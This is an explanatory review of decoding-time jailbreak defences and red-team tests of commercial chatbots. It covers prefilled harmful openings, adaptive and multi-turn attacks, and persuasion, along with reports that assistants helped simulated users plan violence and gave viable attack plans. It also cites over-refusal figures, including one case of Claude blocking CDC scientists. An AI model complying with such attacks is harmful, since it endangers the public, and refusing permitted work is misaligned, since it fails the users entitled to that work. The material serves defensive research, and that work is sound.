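The sampling change that Ouyang and colleagues suggested in 2022, with a smaller model guiding a larger one, came from research on controlling the tone and topic of text. PPLM, a method from 2019, used a small classifier to push a large model's activations towards text with a chosen property, such as a positive tone. GeDi, from 2020, had a small model reweight the large model's predictions directly:

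P(v | polite) ∝ P_large(v) · P_small(polite | v)^ω

Each probability also depends on the text so far, and ω sets the strength of the guidance. Suppose the large model gives an insult a probability of 60% and a neutral word 40%. The small model puts the chance that the text is polite at 10% if the insult comes next and 90% if the neutral word does. With ω = 1, the products are 0.06 and 0.36, and dividing each by their sum lowers the insult's probability to about 14%.

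Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to jailbreaks in *SafeDecoding*. They noticed that when an attack made "Sure" the most probable first word, words that begin a refusal were often still among the model's top choices. Their method uses a second model, called the expert, to raise the probability of those words.

To make the expert, the researchers gave the original model 36 harmful requests and kept the answers in which it refused. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model on these refusals. When a user sends a prompt, both models predict the next token, and the software considers only tokens that both rank highly. It gives each one the score

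P(v) = p_original(v) + α[p_expert(v) − p_original(v)]

and rescales the scores into probabilities. The researchers set α to 3 and applied the formula only to the first two tokens. After that, the original model continued alone.

Suppose an attack leads the original model to give "Sure" an 80% probability of being the first word and "Sorry" 5%, while the expert gives them 10% and 85%. "Sure" scores 0.8 + 3(0.1 − 0.8) = −1.3 and "Sorry" scores 0.05 + 3(0.85 − 0.05) = 2.45, so the answer begins with "Sorry". On a harmless request, the two models should make similar predictions, so the formula should change little.

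The researchers tested SafeDecoding on Vicuna, an open chat model from 2023 with weak refusals. Six existing attacks succeeded with 40–100% of their prompts without SafeDecoding and 0–9% with it. However, the researchers counted an answer as safe if it contained a stock refusal phrase, which favours a defence that inserts such phrases. In 31 of 250 responses, the model refused at first and then agreed to help. GPT-4's ratings of harm are better evidence. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating fell from 3.6–4.9, depending on the attack, to 1.1–1.4.

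Studies disagree about how much over-refusal SafeDecoding causes. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) found that it raised Llama 2's mistaken refusals on XSTest from 20.0% to 28.4%. Howard and colleagues found a much larger effect on Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 2.0, where the model answered 56% of the harmless XSTest prompts with SafeDecoding and 89% without it. On another set of harmless prompts, the model answered 34% with SafeDecoding and 88% without it.

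By contrast, *SoK* (2026), a comparison of jailbreak defences, reports that SafeDecoding reduced over-refusal on Llama-3.1-8B from 8.0% to 6.4%. It also reports a higher attack success rate with the defence (4.5%) than without it (2.5%), so that version may have steered only weakly. The expert could explain part of the disagreement, because Howard and colleagues used a published one built for Llama 3, not Llama 3.1. An operator can't assume that an expert that worked with one model will suit another.

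A later method, SafeInfer, combines guided token selection with a change to the model's activations. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) reports that, in one jailbreak test, attacks succeeded 34.9% of the time with guided selection alone and 23.7% with both. Over-refusal on Llama 2 rose from 17.8% to 20.1%.

### A small expert that also saves time

SafeDecoding steers the opening of an answer, where trained refusals are already strongest, so it adds little if an attacker can supply that opening. When Wang and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B the first ten tokens of harmful answers, it continued harmfully 33.0% of the time without a defence and 33.9% with SafeDecoding.

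Their own method uses a second model throughout the answer. They trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on the recovery examples that Qi and colleagues proposed, which start with a harmful answer and turn into a refusal. The small model then guides a much larger one, which doesn't need to be retrained.

Running two models would normally slow down the answer. The researchers avoided this with speculative sampling, a common way to speed up a large model. The small model drafts several tokens, and the large one checks them all at once, which is faster than writing them one at a time.

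The checking also provides a warning sign. On an ordinary request, the two models usually agree, so most of the drafted tokens survive. On a harmful request, the large model may start to comply while the small one tries to refuse. For each block of b tokens, the software calculates the match ratio:

β = (number of drafted tokens accepted) / b

In a block of seven tokens, six acceptances give a ratio of 0.86 and two give 0.29. While the ratio is high, the software mostly follows the large model. When it falls below a threshold, the software pools the top choices of both models and gives the small model more weight. The answer can then include a refusal even if the large model ranks it low.

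The table compares this method with SafeDecoding and with training the large model directly on the same kind of recovery examples. The first two columns of figures give the share of harmful openings that a model continued harmfully, and the last column gives mistaken refusals on XSTest.

| Defence | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | Harmless prompts refused by Llama 2 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33.0% | 68.2% | 20.0% |
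| SafeDecoding | 33.9% | 64.6% | 28.4% |
| Training the large model | 1.2% | 20.6% | 29.6% |
| Speculative safety-aware decoding | 3.6% | 10.9% | 20.8% |

This is a good result for a method that also made both models faster. However, both became worse at maths, with Llama 2 7B's score falling from 15.9% to 13.7% and Llama 2 13B's from 32.3% to 26.5%. TinyLlama is poor at maths, so its influence makes answers worse whenever the software mistakes an ordinary disagreement for a sign of danger.

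The method also depends on the small model detecting the harm. If neither model detects a disguised harmful request, the match ratio stays high and the software keeps following the large model. On Vicuna, the method was slightly worse than SafeDecoding against existing jailbreaks that didn't supply an opening. The researchers suggest this may be because the two models have different conversational styles. None of the large models they tested had more than 13 billion parameters.

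### Choosing among several answers

Repeated draws can help the defender too. Suppose a jailbreak reverses the two-token example, so that complying has a logit of 6 and refusing a logit of 2. Under greedy decoding, the model complies every time. At temperature 2, each draw has an 11.9% chance of being a refusal, so there is a 72% chance that at least one of ten draws is a refusal.

Best-of-n selection takes advantage of this. The model writes n answers, a separate model scores them, and the user receives only the one with the best score. If each answer has probability q of being harmful and the scorer never makes a mistake, the defence fails only when all n answers are harmful, which has probability qⁿ. The defence is therefore weakest against the most effective jailbreaks, which raise q the most. With 16 answers, it fails 19% of the time if q is 0.9 and 85% of the time if q is 0.99.

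In *Saffron-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested best-of-n by giving Llama 3 8B the opening of a harmful answer and letting it write up to 32 more tokens. A small version of the safety classifier Llama Guard scored the candidates. At a fixed computing budget, best-of-n reduced the attack success rate from 89.7% to 58.2% on one set of requests and from 66.0% to 28.5% on another.

More elaborate searches, which score partial answers and extend the most promising ones, did worse with the same amount of computing. On the first set, two of them reduced the rate only to 75.8% and 79.4%. These searches help with reasoning problems, but here they used too much of that computing to run the scorer. Choosing among ten possible next tokens, for example, means running the scorer ten times.

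The researchers therefore trained a scorer that rates every possible next token in a single pass. Their search with this scorer, Saffron-1, reduced attack success rates to 40.9% on the first set and 17.5% on the second at the same budget. Best-of-n needed about three times as much computing to reach a 40% success rate on the first set. A wider Saffron-1 search that kept 64 candidates at each step lowered that set's rate to 33.6%.

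Real scorers also make mistakes, and drawing more answers gives those mistakes more chances to affect which answer is chosen. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied a common version of best-of-N sampling in which a safety filter discards some answers and a reward model picks the best of the rest. This method returns an unsafe answer if one gets past the filter and outscores every safe one.

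Let ψ be the probability that a single draw is unsafe, passes the filter and scores higher than any safe answer can. The chance of returning an unsafe answer from N draws is then at least

1 − (1 − ψ)^N

The same formula describes a user's repeated attempts. If ψ is 1%, the chance is at least 63% with 100 draws and 99% with 500. A filter that is almost always right can still protect poorly if the reward model gives high scores to the answers the filter misses.

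In the researchers' experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, the effect was much smaller. They drew 256 answers to each of 714 harmful prompts, filtered them with Llama Guard and ranked them with each of two reward models. With one reward model, the share of selected answers that a separate classifier judged unsafe rose from 9.1% with a single draw to 13.4% with 256. With the other, it fell to 6.8%. Both cases used the same answers and filter, so the difference came entirely from the ranking. An operator can check before deployment whether harm rises with the number of draws.

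Wachi and colleagues also tested a selection rule that limits how strongly the reward model can favour any one answer. With the first reward model, this rule kept harm closer to the filter's own error rate. With the second, harm was slightly higher than when taking the top answer, at 8.7% against 6.8%. Neither rule can remove unsafe answers that the filter has accepted.

### Going back to rewrite an answer

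Best-of-n uses computation to generate several complete answers even when the first is fine. A rollback method generates one answer, checks it along the way and rewrites only the part that looks unsafe. It then lets the model continue, unlike a classifier that halts the answer.

In *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the software holds back the latest 40 tokens from the user. After every 20 new tokens, a guard model checks the whole answer so far. If it finds a problem, the software deletes the 40 hidden tokens and returns the model to its earlier state. It then prompts the model to criticise what it wrote, beginning with an apology. This self-criticism replaces the deleted tokens, and the answer continues from there. The software can do this up to five times.

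The self-criticism is a form of explained refusal, but here the explanation also helps produce the refusal, because the model is more likely to stop once its answer contains a reason to stop. That reason may still be inaccurate, since the software prompts the model to apologise for inappropriate text without specifying what the guard found.

The researchers tested CARE with Qwen2.5-7B on BeaverTails, a general safety benchmark. CARE reduced the share of harmful responses from 12.3% without any intervention to 4.5%. They also tried contrastive decoding, which steers a model away from the predictions of a second model whose refusals have been removed. When they applied it to every token at full strength, it reduced harmful responses to 6.6% but made the answers so poor that they almost never beat GPT-4o's in a comparison of quality. When they applied it only after a rollback, it reduced harmful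 responses to 4.6%, and the answers beat GPT-4o's about half the time. With self-criticism, the answers beat GPT-4o's 56% of the time.

Intervening only when a detector found a problem avoided most of the damage, as with the gate that Ding and colleagues added to activation steering.

Unlike SafeDecoding, rollback can catch harm that appears in the middle of an answer, but it can't take back text that has already left the buffer. If the guard detects a set of harmful instructions only at the 200th token, the user has already seen about 160. A longer buffer would help, but the user would wait longer for the first word. The undefended model was already safe on nearly 88% of the test prompts, so the results provide little evidence of how well the guard handles deliberately disguised text.

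### Keeping the greedy refusal

The methods so far try to make answers safer than the model's own. Refusal-gated decoding, which Howard and colleagues released in July 2026 and revised in October, has a narrower aim. It lets an operator use a high temperature without losing the refusals that the model would give under greedy decoding. It works as follows:

1. The model starts a greedy answer that the user doesn't see.
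2. After each token, the software compares the draft with a list of known refusal openings. The word "I" still matches, because it could become "I cannot help".
3. If the draft stops matching, the software discards it and samples a new answer from the original prompt at the chosen temperature.
4. If the draft keeps matching, the model finishes it, and the user receives this greedy refusal.

Most answers that aren't refusals stop matching almost immediately. The discarded draft averaged 1.4 to 3.1 tokens, depending on the model, and the software reused its earlier processing of the prompt. The median wait for a non-refusal rose by 2.2% to 4.3%. Writing a full greedy answer first and then sampling another nearly doubled the median wait.

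At temperature 2.0, the method raised the average share of greedy refusals preserved from 91.9% to 98.3%. The improvement was larger over repeated attempts: the share of greedily refused prompts that produced at least one coherent non-refusal in ten draws fell from 14.5–38.2% to 1.5–11.9%. Once the software has recognised a refusal, repeating the same prompt doesn't help an attacker, because the decision no longer depends on chance. Refusal tokens with a threshold have the same effect, but the model has to learn the tokens in training.

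The remaining failures came mainly from refusals with unusual wording. The software missed 20.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's greedy refusals, but sampling usually produced another refusal, so only 4.3% were lost. Most of the missed refusals began by deflecting the request, objecting to it or declining in words that weren't on the list.

Like the defence by Kaneko and colleagues, the software can miss explained refusals that don't contain a stock phrase. A developer who wants varied, natural explanations would need a different way to detect refusals.

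Howard and colleagues tested a variant in which a simple classifier uses the model's activation at the end of the prompt to estimate whether the greedy answer will be a refusal. When the classifier is confident, the software skips the check of the wording. This variant preserved about as many refusals as the version without the classifier and added at most 0.5% to the median wait. However, the researchers had calculated the activations in advance for six of the seven models, so that figure leaves out a small part of the added time.

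Refusal-gated decoding keeps every greedy refusal, including mistaken refusals of harmless prompts. Under random sampling at temperature 2.0, the model would sometimes have answered these prompts. Depending on the model and test set, the share of harmless prompts answered fell by 0.2 to 8.1 percentage points, while the share of harmful prompts refused rose by 0.4 to 10.9 points.

The method also adds no protection once a jailbreak has changed the greedy answer. In the reversed example, the hidden draft begins to comply, so the software discards it and samples normally. The sampled answer then complies 98.2% of the time at temperature 1 and 88.1% at temperature 2. The researchers acknowledge this limit and suggest using training or a separate moderation system to determine what the model refuses. Their largest set of harmful prompts contained only plain requests, so the main results concern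 random failures more than manipulation.

### Costs and adaptive attacks

These methods add different amounts of overhead for an operator, and several require a second model. The table lists the measured overhead and side effects. The studies used different models and prompts, so the figures can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Second model | Cost | Effect on harmless requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
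| SafeDecoding | Safety-tuned copy of the model | 3% to 7% more time per token | From slightly fewer refusals to many more |
| Speculative safety-aware decoding | Small expert | 8% to 29% less time per token | 0.8 points more refusals on XSTest |
| Best-of-n | Scorer | n full answers, plus scoring | Depends on the scorer |
| CARE | Guard | An average wait of 57 tokens, including the first 40 | Targets only flagged text, so false alarms matter |
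| Refusal-gated decoding | None | 2.2% to 4.3% longer median wait | 0.2 to 8.1 points fewer answered |

A user may barely notice the wait for 57 tokens in a single chat reply. Generating 16 answers instead of one costs a provider with millions of users much more, so best-of-n makes more sense for prompts that another system has already flagged as risky.

These figures don't measure how well the methods would work against an attacker who knows which one is in use. The main tests used existing attacks, attacker-supplied openings or plain harmful requests. An adaptive attacker would target the component that makes the safety decision, which is the expert in SafeDecoding, the scorer in best-of-n and the guard in CARE. If neither the main model nor this component detects a disguised harmful request, the defence adds little to the model's original refusals. Xu and colleagues expected new attacks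 on SafeDecoding and suggested varying its settings at random, which could make the defence harder to predict but wouldn't help if the expert had misclassified the request.

Refusal-gated decoding has no separate judge to deceive, but an attacker can keep rewording a prompt until the greedy answer changes. Removing randomness could make this easier, because a wording that works once will usually work again. The ten-draw test covers the simplest form of persistence, which is repeating the same prompt. A stronger test would let an attacker revise each prompt after seeing the reply, and would count how many harmful requests eventually succeeded.

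Users who run the model's weights themselves can bypass all of these controls, so Qiu and colleagues describe this kind of defence as suitable only for closed models.

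## How refusals hold up in tests of deployed systems

Keeping the weights private lets a provider enforce its sampling controls, but anyone with an account can still send prompts. In tests of commercial assistants since late 2025, rates of harmful help have ranged from under 1% to 100%. The range reflects both real differences between assistants and differences in how researchers set up and scored the tests.

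### What a success rate measures

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) describes automated attacks on three of Anthropic's recent models. It counts attempts:

attack success rate = confirmed jailbreaks / total attempts × 100%

An attempt counts as confirmed when at least four of five judges rule the answer harmful. The table compares an adaptive search, which improves its prompts using the model's replies, with persuasion, which uses a single message and no feedback.

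| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One-message persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |

Persuasion rarely worked on Fable 5, but on Fable 5.1 it did nearly as well as the full search. A good result for one version of a model is therefore weak evidence about the next version.

Counting by request would give higher figures, because the researchers attacked the same requests several times.

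The number of tries also affects the results for longer conversations. *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-turn attacks, gives success rates after one, five and ten tries. After ten, the attacks had succeeded more than 88% of the time on each of five models when judged by Llama Guard, and more than 78% when judged by GPT-4o-mini.

Judges disagree because many conversations have no clear outcome. A model might refuse the final request after already giving away useful information, or meet part of a harmful aim without an obvious violation. *MT-JailBench* (2026) compares the success rates originally reported for several attacks with the rates when three judges had to agree. Rates fell most for attacks whose designers had used lenient yes-or-no judges, so some attacks had looked stronger than others partly because of how they were scored.

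Many judges also check only whether the model refused. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) built a stricter test in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, using 313 harmful requests. A language model decides whether each answer is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing − 2) / 8

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A vague answer that complies might get 2 for specificity and 3 for convincingness, for a score of 0.375. A judge that looked only for refusals would count the same answer as a complete success for the attack. Under the stricter scoring, many published attacks were much weaker than they had seemed, because the disguised prompts that got past refusals also made the answers worse.

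Jailbreaks may weaken newer models less than older ones. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards rather than from academic papers, and found that the strongest models kept their abilities. A jailbreak that works on a current assistant is therefore more likely to produce something usable than the 2024 results suggest.

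Test results probably depend most on whether the attack can adapt to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues designed new attacks against 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Most published results for steering and sampling controls are therefore probably optimistic, as are OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak results for GPT-6 Astra.

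### Users who say they want to hurt someone

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN tested chatbots with undisguised requests. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that in November and December 2025, researchers posing as 13-year-old boys tried ten chatbots in 18 scenarios, including school shootings and political assassinations. The simulated users signalled an interest in violence, and Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* adds that the prompts contained clues such as racist remarks. The conversations then escalated towards an attack.

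The researchers counted 720 responses, an average of four for each chatbot in each scenario. About 75% gave actionable help and 12% discouraged violence. Perplexity helped in every response and Meta AI in 97%. Only Snapchat's My AI and Claude refused more than half the time, and Claude discouraged violence in 76% of its responses.

Discouragement and refusal are separate measures. If 75% of responses helped and 12% discouraged, at least 13% did neither. A hard refusal would count as neither, because it withholds help without trying to change the user's mind. Claude often offered crisis helplines when it refused, and safe-completion training also rewards this sort of explained refusal. My AI mostly refused too, but it did not consistently discourage users.

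The study mainly provides evidence about whether a chatbot connects a request to what the user said a few messages earlier. Some of the help, such as a map of a school campus, would be harmless in another conversation, so a model that judges each message separately would have no reason to refuse. The study provides little evidence about jailbreaks, because the users did not hide their intentions.

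These results are about a year old. Meta told CNN it had taken steps to fix the problem, and Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models since the tests.

### Persuasion and persistence

Ordinary persuasion can also weaken a refusal. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested seven well-known principles of persuasion, such as appeals to authority, on GPT-4o mini. The prompts made two objectionable requests, one for an insult and one for help making a regulated drug. Each persuasive prompt had a matching version without the persuasion.

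Over 28,000 conversations, GPT-4o mini complied with 33.3% of the plain prompts and 72.0% of the persuasive ones. The matched prompts make this stronger evidence than most jailbreak studies provide, because most have no comparable control. But GPT-4o mini was a small model that already complied with a third of the plain prompts, and a smaller trial with the full GPT-4o found a weaker effect. I don't expect the same increase on a 2026 model, though the figures for Fable 5.1 suggest that persuasion still works.

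Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested models against both single-message and multi-turn attacks. Cisco sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses. According to eSecurity Planet's *Multi-Turn Attacks Expose Ongoing Weaknesses Across Frontier AI Models*, the tests covered 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single messages and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn conversations.

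Longer conversations didn't always help the attacker. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* reports that Gemini 3 Pro's attack success rate rose by more than 55 percentage points in the multi-turn test, while the rates for all three of Amazon's Nova models fell. Nova 2 Lite did fairly badly on single messages but had the lowest multi-turn rate of all the models. For more than half of the models, the two rates differed by at least 15 points, so a company that chose a model on single-message results could easily pick the wrong one.

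Cisco also tested models with conversations about biological weapons. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says the researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. It also gives a range of 8% to 88%, but those figures match the general test of 15 models and shouldn't be read as success rates for biology. The article doesn't say whether the information the researchers obtained would have helped anyone make a weapon.

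The same article describes a drawback of stricter refusals. Claude's restrictions blocked scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with information on pathogens during a hantavirus outbreak.

### The GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, secretly tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would give a tester a workable plan for an attack. GAO assigned two platforms to a scenario about an explosive device and two to one about the electrical grid. Its report *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, found that all four produced information that GAO judged viable for an attack, each in under 12 hours.

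*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the full report, says the testers used ordinary accounts and posed as people who knew little about AI. They began with prompts from published sources, which failed on every platform. Then they improvised an adaptive attack by hand, basing each message on the last reply, and succeeded with common techniques that GAO has not disclosed.

GAO also checked the answers much more thoroughly than an automated judge would. It consulted experts, including a bomb squad commander, and investigated whether parts of the plans were practical. It called information viable if a person could probably carry out a plan made with it. GAO didn't build or attack anything, and it couldn't verify every step.

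Every platform's safeguards reacted at some point, by refusing, removing text or suspending an account. One company suspended the testers' account only after the testing ended. OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found that three (0.9%) fell short of its current policy, but the attacker still got what they wanted in that test.

A tester can assemble a plan from answers that mostly look acceptable on their own. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) quotes a similar breakdown from one of the companies, which it doesn't name. Of more than 300 prompts, about a third got benign answers, a third refusals and a third redirections to something safer. Safe-completion training is meant to produce such redirections, but they didn't stop the testers here.

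Four tests are too few to estimate a success rate. If the true chance of success were 50% per test, all four would succeed only one time in 16, so the safeguards probably fail more often than not against testers like these. But four successes would be unsurprising if the true rate were 70%. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO tested each platform once and didn't reveal which platform gave which result, so its results can't be used to rank the platforms.

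According to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), the companies objected that GAO had no control group of people using a search engine. GAO agrees that the information wasn't new, but says the platforms turned it into a plan within hours instead of weeks or months. The criticism is fair, because only a comparison with people who had no chatbot could measure the time saved. It doesn't affect the finding that all four chatbots' refusals failed.

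SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, added that GAO had used a paid American account, a type the company considers lower risk and moderates differently. All four companies say they have improved their safeguards since the spring, and repeating the tests would show by how much.

### The time and money an attack takes

Since a determined tester usually gets past a model's safeguards eventually, some evaluators measure how much effort it takes. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, looks for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work across many harmful requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier model and more than 7 hours on the later one.

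That is an improvement of about 40 times, but the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. And only the first attacker has to spend the seven hours, since someone with no skill can reuse a published method until the developer blocks it.

The institute sometimes has far more access than a real attacker. CyberScoop reported that when the institute worked with OpenAI on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent in 2025, OpenAI gave it safeguard prototypes, versions of the models without safeguards and access to OpenAI's internal monitoring models. Such access helps testers find weaknesses sooner, so an outsider may need more hours than they do.

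FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested the models under identical conditions in July 2026. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the jailbreak attempts.

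"Held" means they withstood FAR.AI's attacks, and a better-funded or more inventive attacker might do better. Still, the gap between the models matters more than the exact prices, because an attacker can choose any assistant on the market. Strong safeguards on two of the models do little to stop someone willing to use the other two.

### Why developers add separate classifiers

Anthropic told GAO that it uses several layers of protection because it assumes any single one can fail. The most important addition to the model's own refusals is usually a classifier, a separate model that estimates whether the user's prompt or the assistant's answer is harmful.

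A classifier doesn't have to help the user, so it isn't subject to the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness that weakens trained refusals. A classifier that reads the assistant's answer can also catch harm that was hidden in the prompt. When a new attack appears, a developer can retrain the classifier without changing the assistant.

If the two layers failed independently, their failure rates would multiply. For example, if a disguise got past the model's refusal 20% of the time and past the classifier 5% of the time (both figures are invented), the harmful answer would reach the user in 0.2 × 0.05 = 1% of attempts. In practice the combined rate is likely to be higher, because a disguise that gets past one layer may well get past the other.

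Anthropic described its first large system of this kind in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote a constitution that lists permitted and restricted content, mainly about chemical weapons. It permits a recipe for mustard, for instance, but not instructions for mustard gas. They used this constitution to train the classifiers, whereas Bai and colleagues had used theirs to train an assistant.

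A language model used the list to write large numbers of example prompts and answers. The researchers had it translate many of them into other languages and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers would learn to recognise restricted content in many forms. They also included harmless examples to limit over-refusal. One classifier reads the prompt, and another reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop the answer partway through.

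Over an estimated 3,000 hours, 183 people tested an early version by looking for a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. That version refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing to deploy, so the researchers built one that needed less computing.

The new version of the classifiers was tested on 10,000 jailbreak prompts written by a language model. It cut the attacks' success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Running the system took 23.7% more computing.

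The model's own refusals therefore stopped 14% of these attacks, and the classifiers stopped about 95% of the rest. The prompts were designed to get past refusals, so the 14% doesn't measure how often the model refuses ordinary harmful requests. The classifiers had an advantage because their training and the test both used synthetic jailbreaks.

A public challenge in February 2025 was a harder test of the protected model. Over about a week, 339 people had more than 300,000 conversations with it. Four of them passed all eight levels, one using a universal jailbreak.

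### Cheaper screening with probes

The 2025 classifiers read prompts and answers separately, so they could miss a harmful answer that looks innocent without its question. For *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's researchers trained a classifier that reads the whole exchange, but running it on every conversation would take a lot of compute.

They reduced the cost by screening all traffic with a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the assistant's internal activations. For an activation h, it calculates

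p = σ(w · h + b)

where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ is the same function that turns reward differences into preference probabilities. The assistant has already calculated h to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no work. Activation steering changes h, whereas the probe only reads it.

If p is high enough, the system sends the exchange to the larger classifier. The probe can raise many false alarms without causing many refusals, because each alarm only triggers a second check. As an invented example, suppose the probe flags 5% of harmless exchanges, and the second classifier uses 20% as much computing as the assistant and refuses 1% of the harmless exchanges it receives. The second check then adds 0.05 × 20% = 1% to the computing used, and the system refuses 0.05 × 1% = 0.05% of harmless exchanges.

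Anthropic's reported results are close to that.

| | 2025 system | 2026 system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Added computing | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | 0.05% |
| Testing by people | Over 3,000 hours, on the early version | 1,700 hours |

In those 1,700 hours, testers made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability, but no universal jailbreak. Anthropic ran these tests on its own system, and the testers sought help with a narrow range of very dangerous subjects. Even so, no other defence described here has produced as strong a result while adding so little over-refusal.

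Another GAO publication cites findings by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and others that no AI system can be fully secured, whether its safeguards are built into the model or added as separate software.

### The model and the product around it

A test of a chat application measures the combined effect of the model, its system prompt, the classifiers and any action the company takes against the user's account. A test through the company's application programming interface (API) may leave out several of these, so the two tests can give different results for the same company.

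The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) compared AI models and consumer products in an audit of online harms. Attempts to get past the models' safeguards succeeded 2% of the time for Anthropic's and 62% for Google's Gemini, and a newer Gemini release was no better. Every application built on a model starts with that model's safeguards, but some consumer products were safer than their underlying models. Meta AI's application blocks harmful requests before they reach the model, which the Centre found blunt but effective, and ChatGPT's application did better than OpenAI's API.

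A company that builds an application on an API therefore can't rely on results for the provider's chat product. It has to test the combination it uses, including its own system prompt.

Users also experience a classifier's block differently from a trained refusal, because the classifier produces a score without a reason. The software can show a stock message, hand the request to another model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, or ask the assistant to write an explanation. If it writes one, the assistant would be explaining a decision it didn't make, so its reason could be wrong in the same way as the steered Gemma's warning about yoga.

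Anthropic's classifiers cover a few subjects where a single detailed answer could do great harm. For most other requests, including many about violence, fraud or self-harm, the right response depends on the user's situation and what they have already said. Much of the protection in these cases still comes from the model's own refusals, and the ten chatbots did badly in these kinds of conversation.
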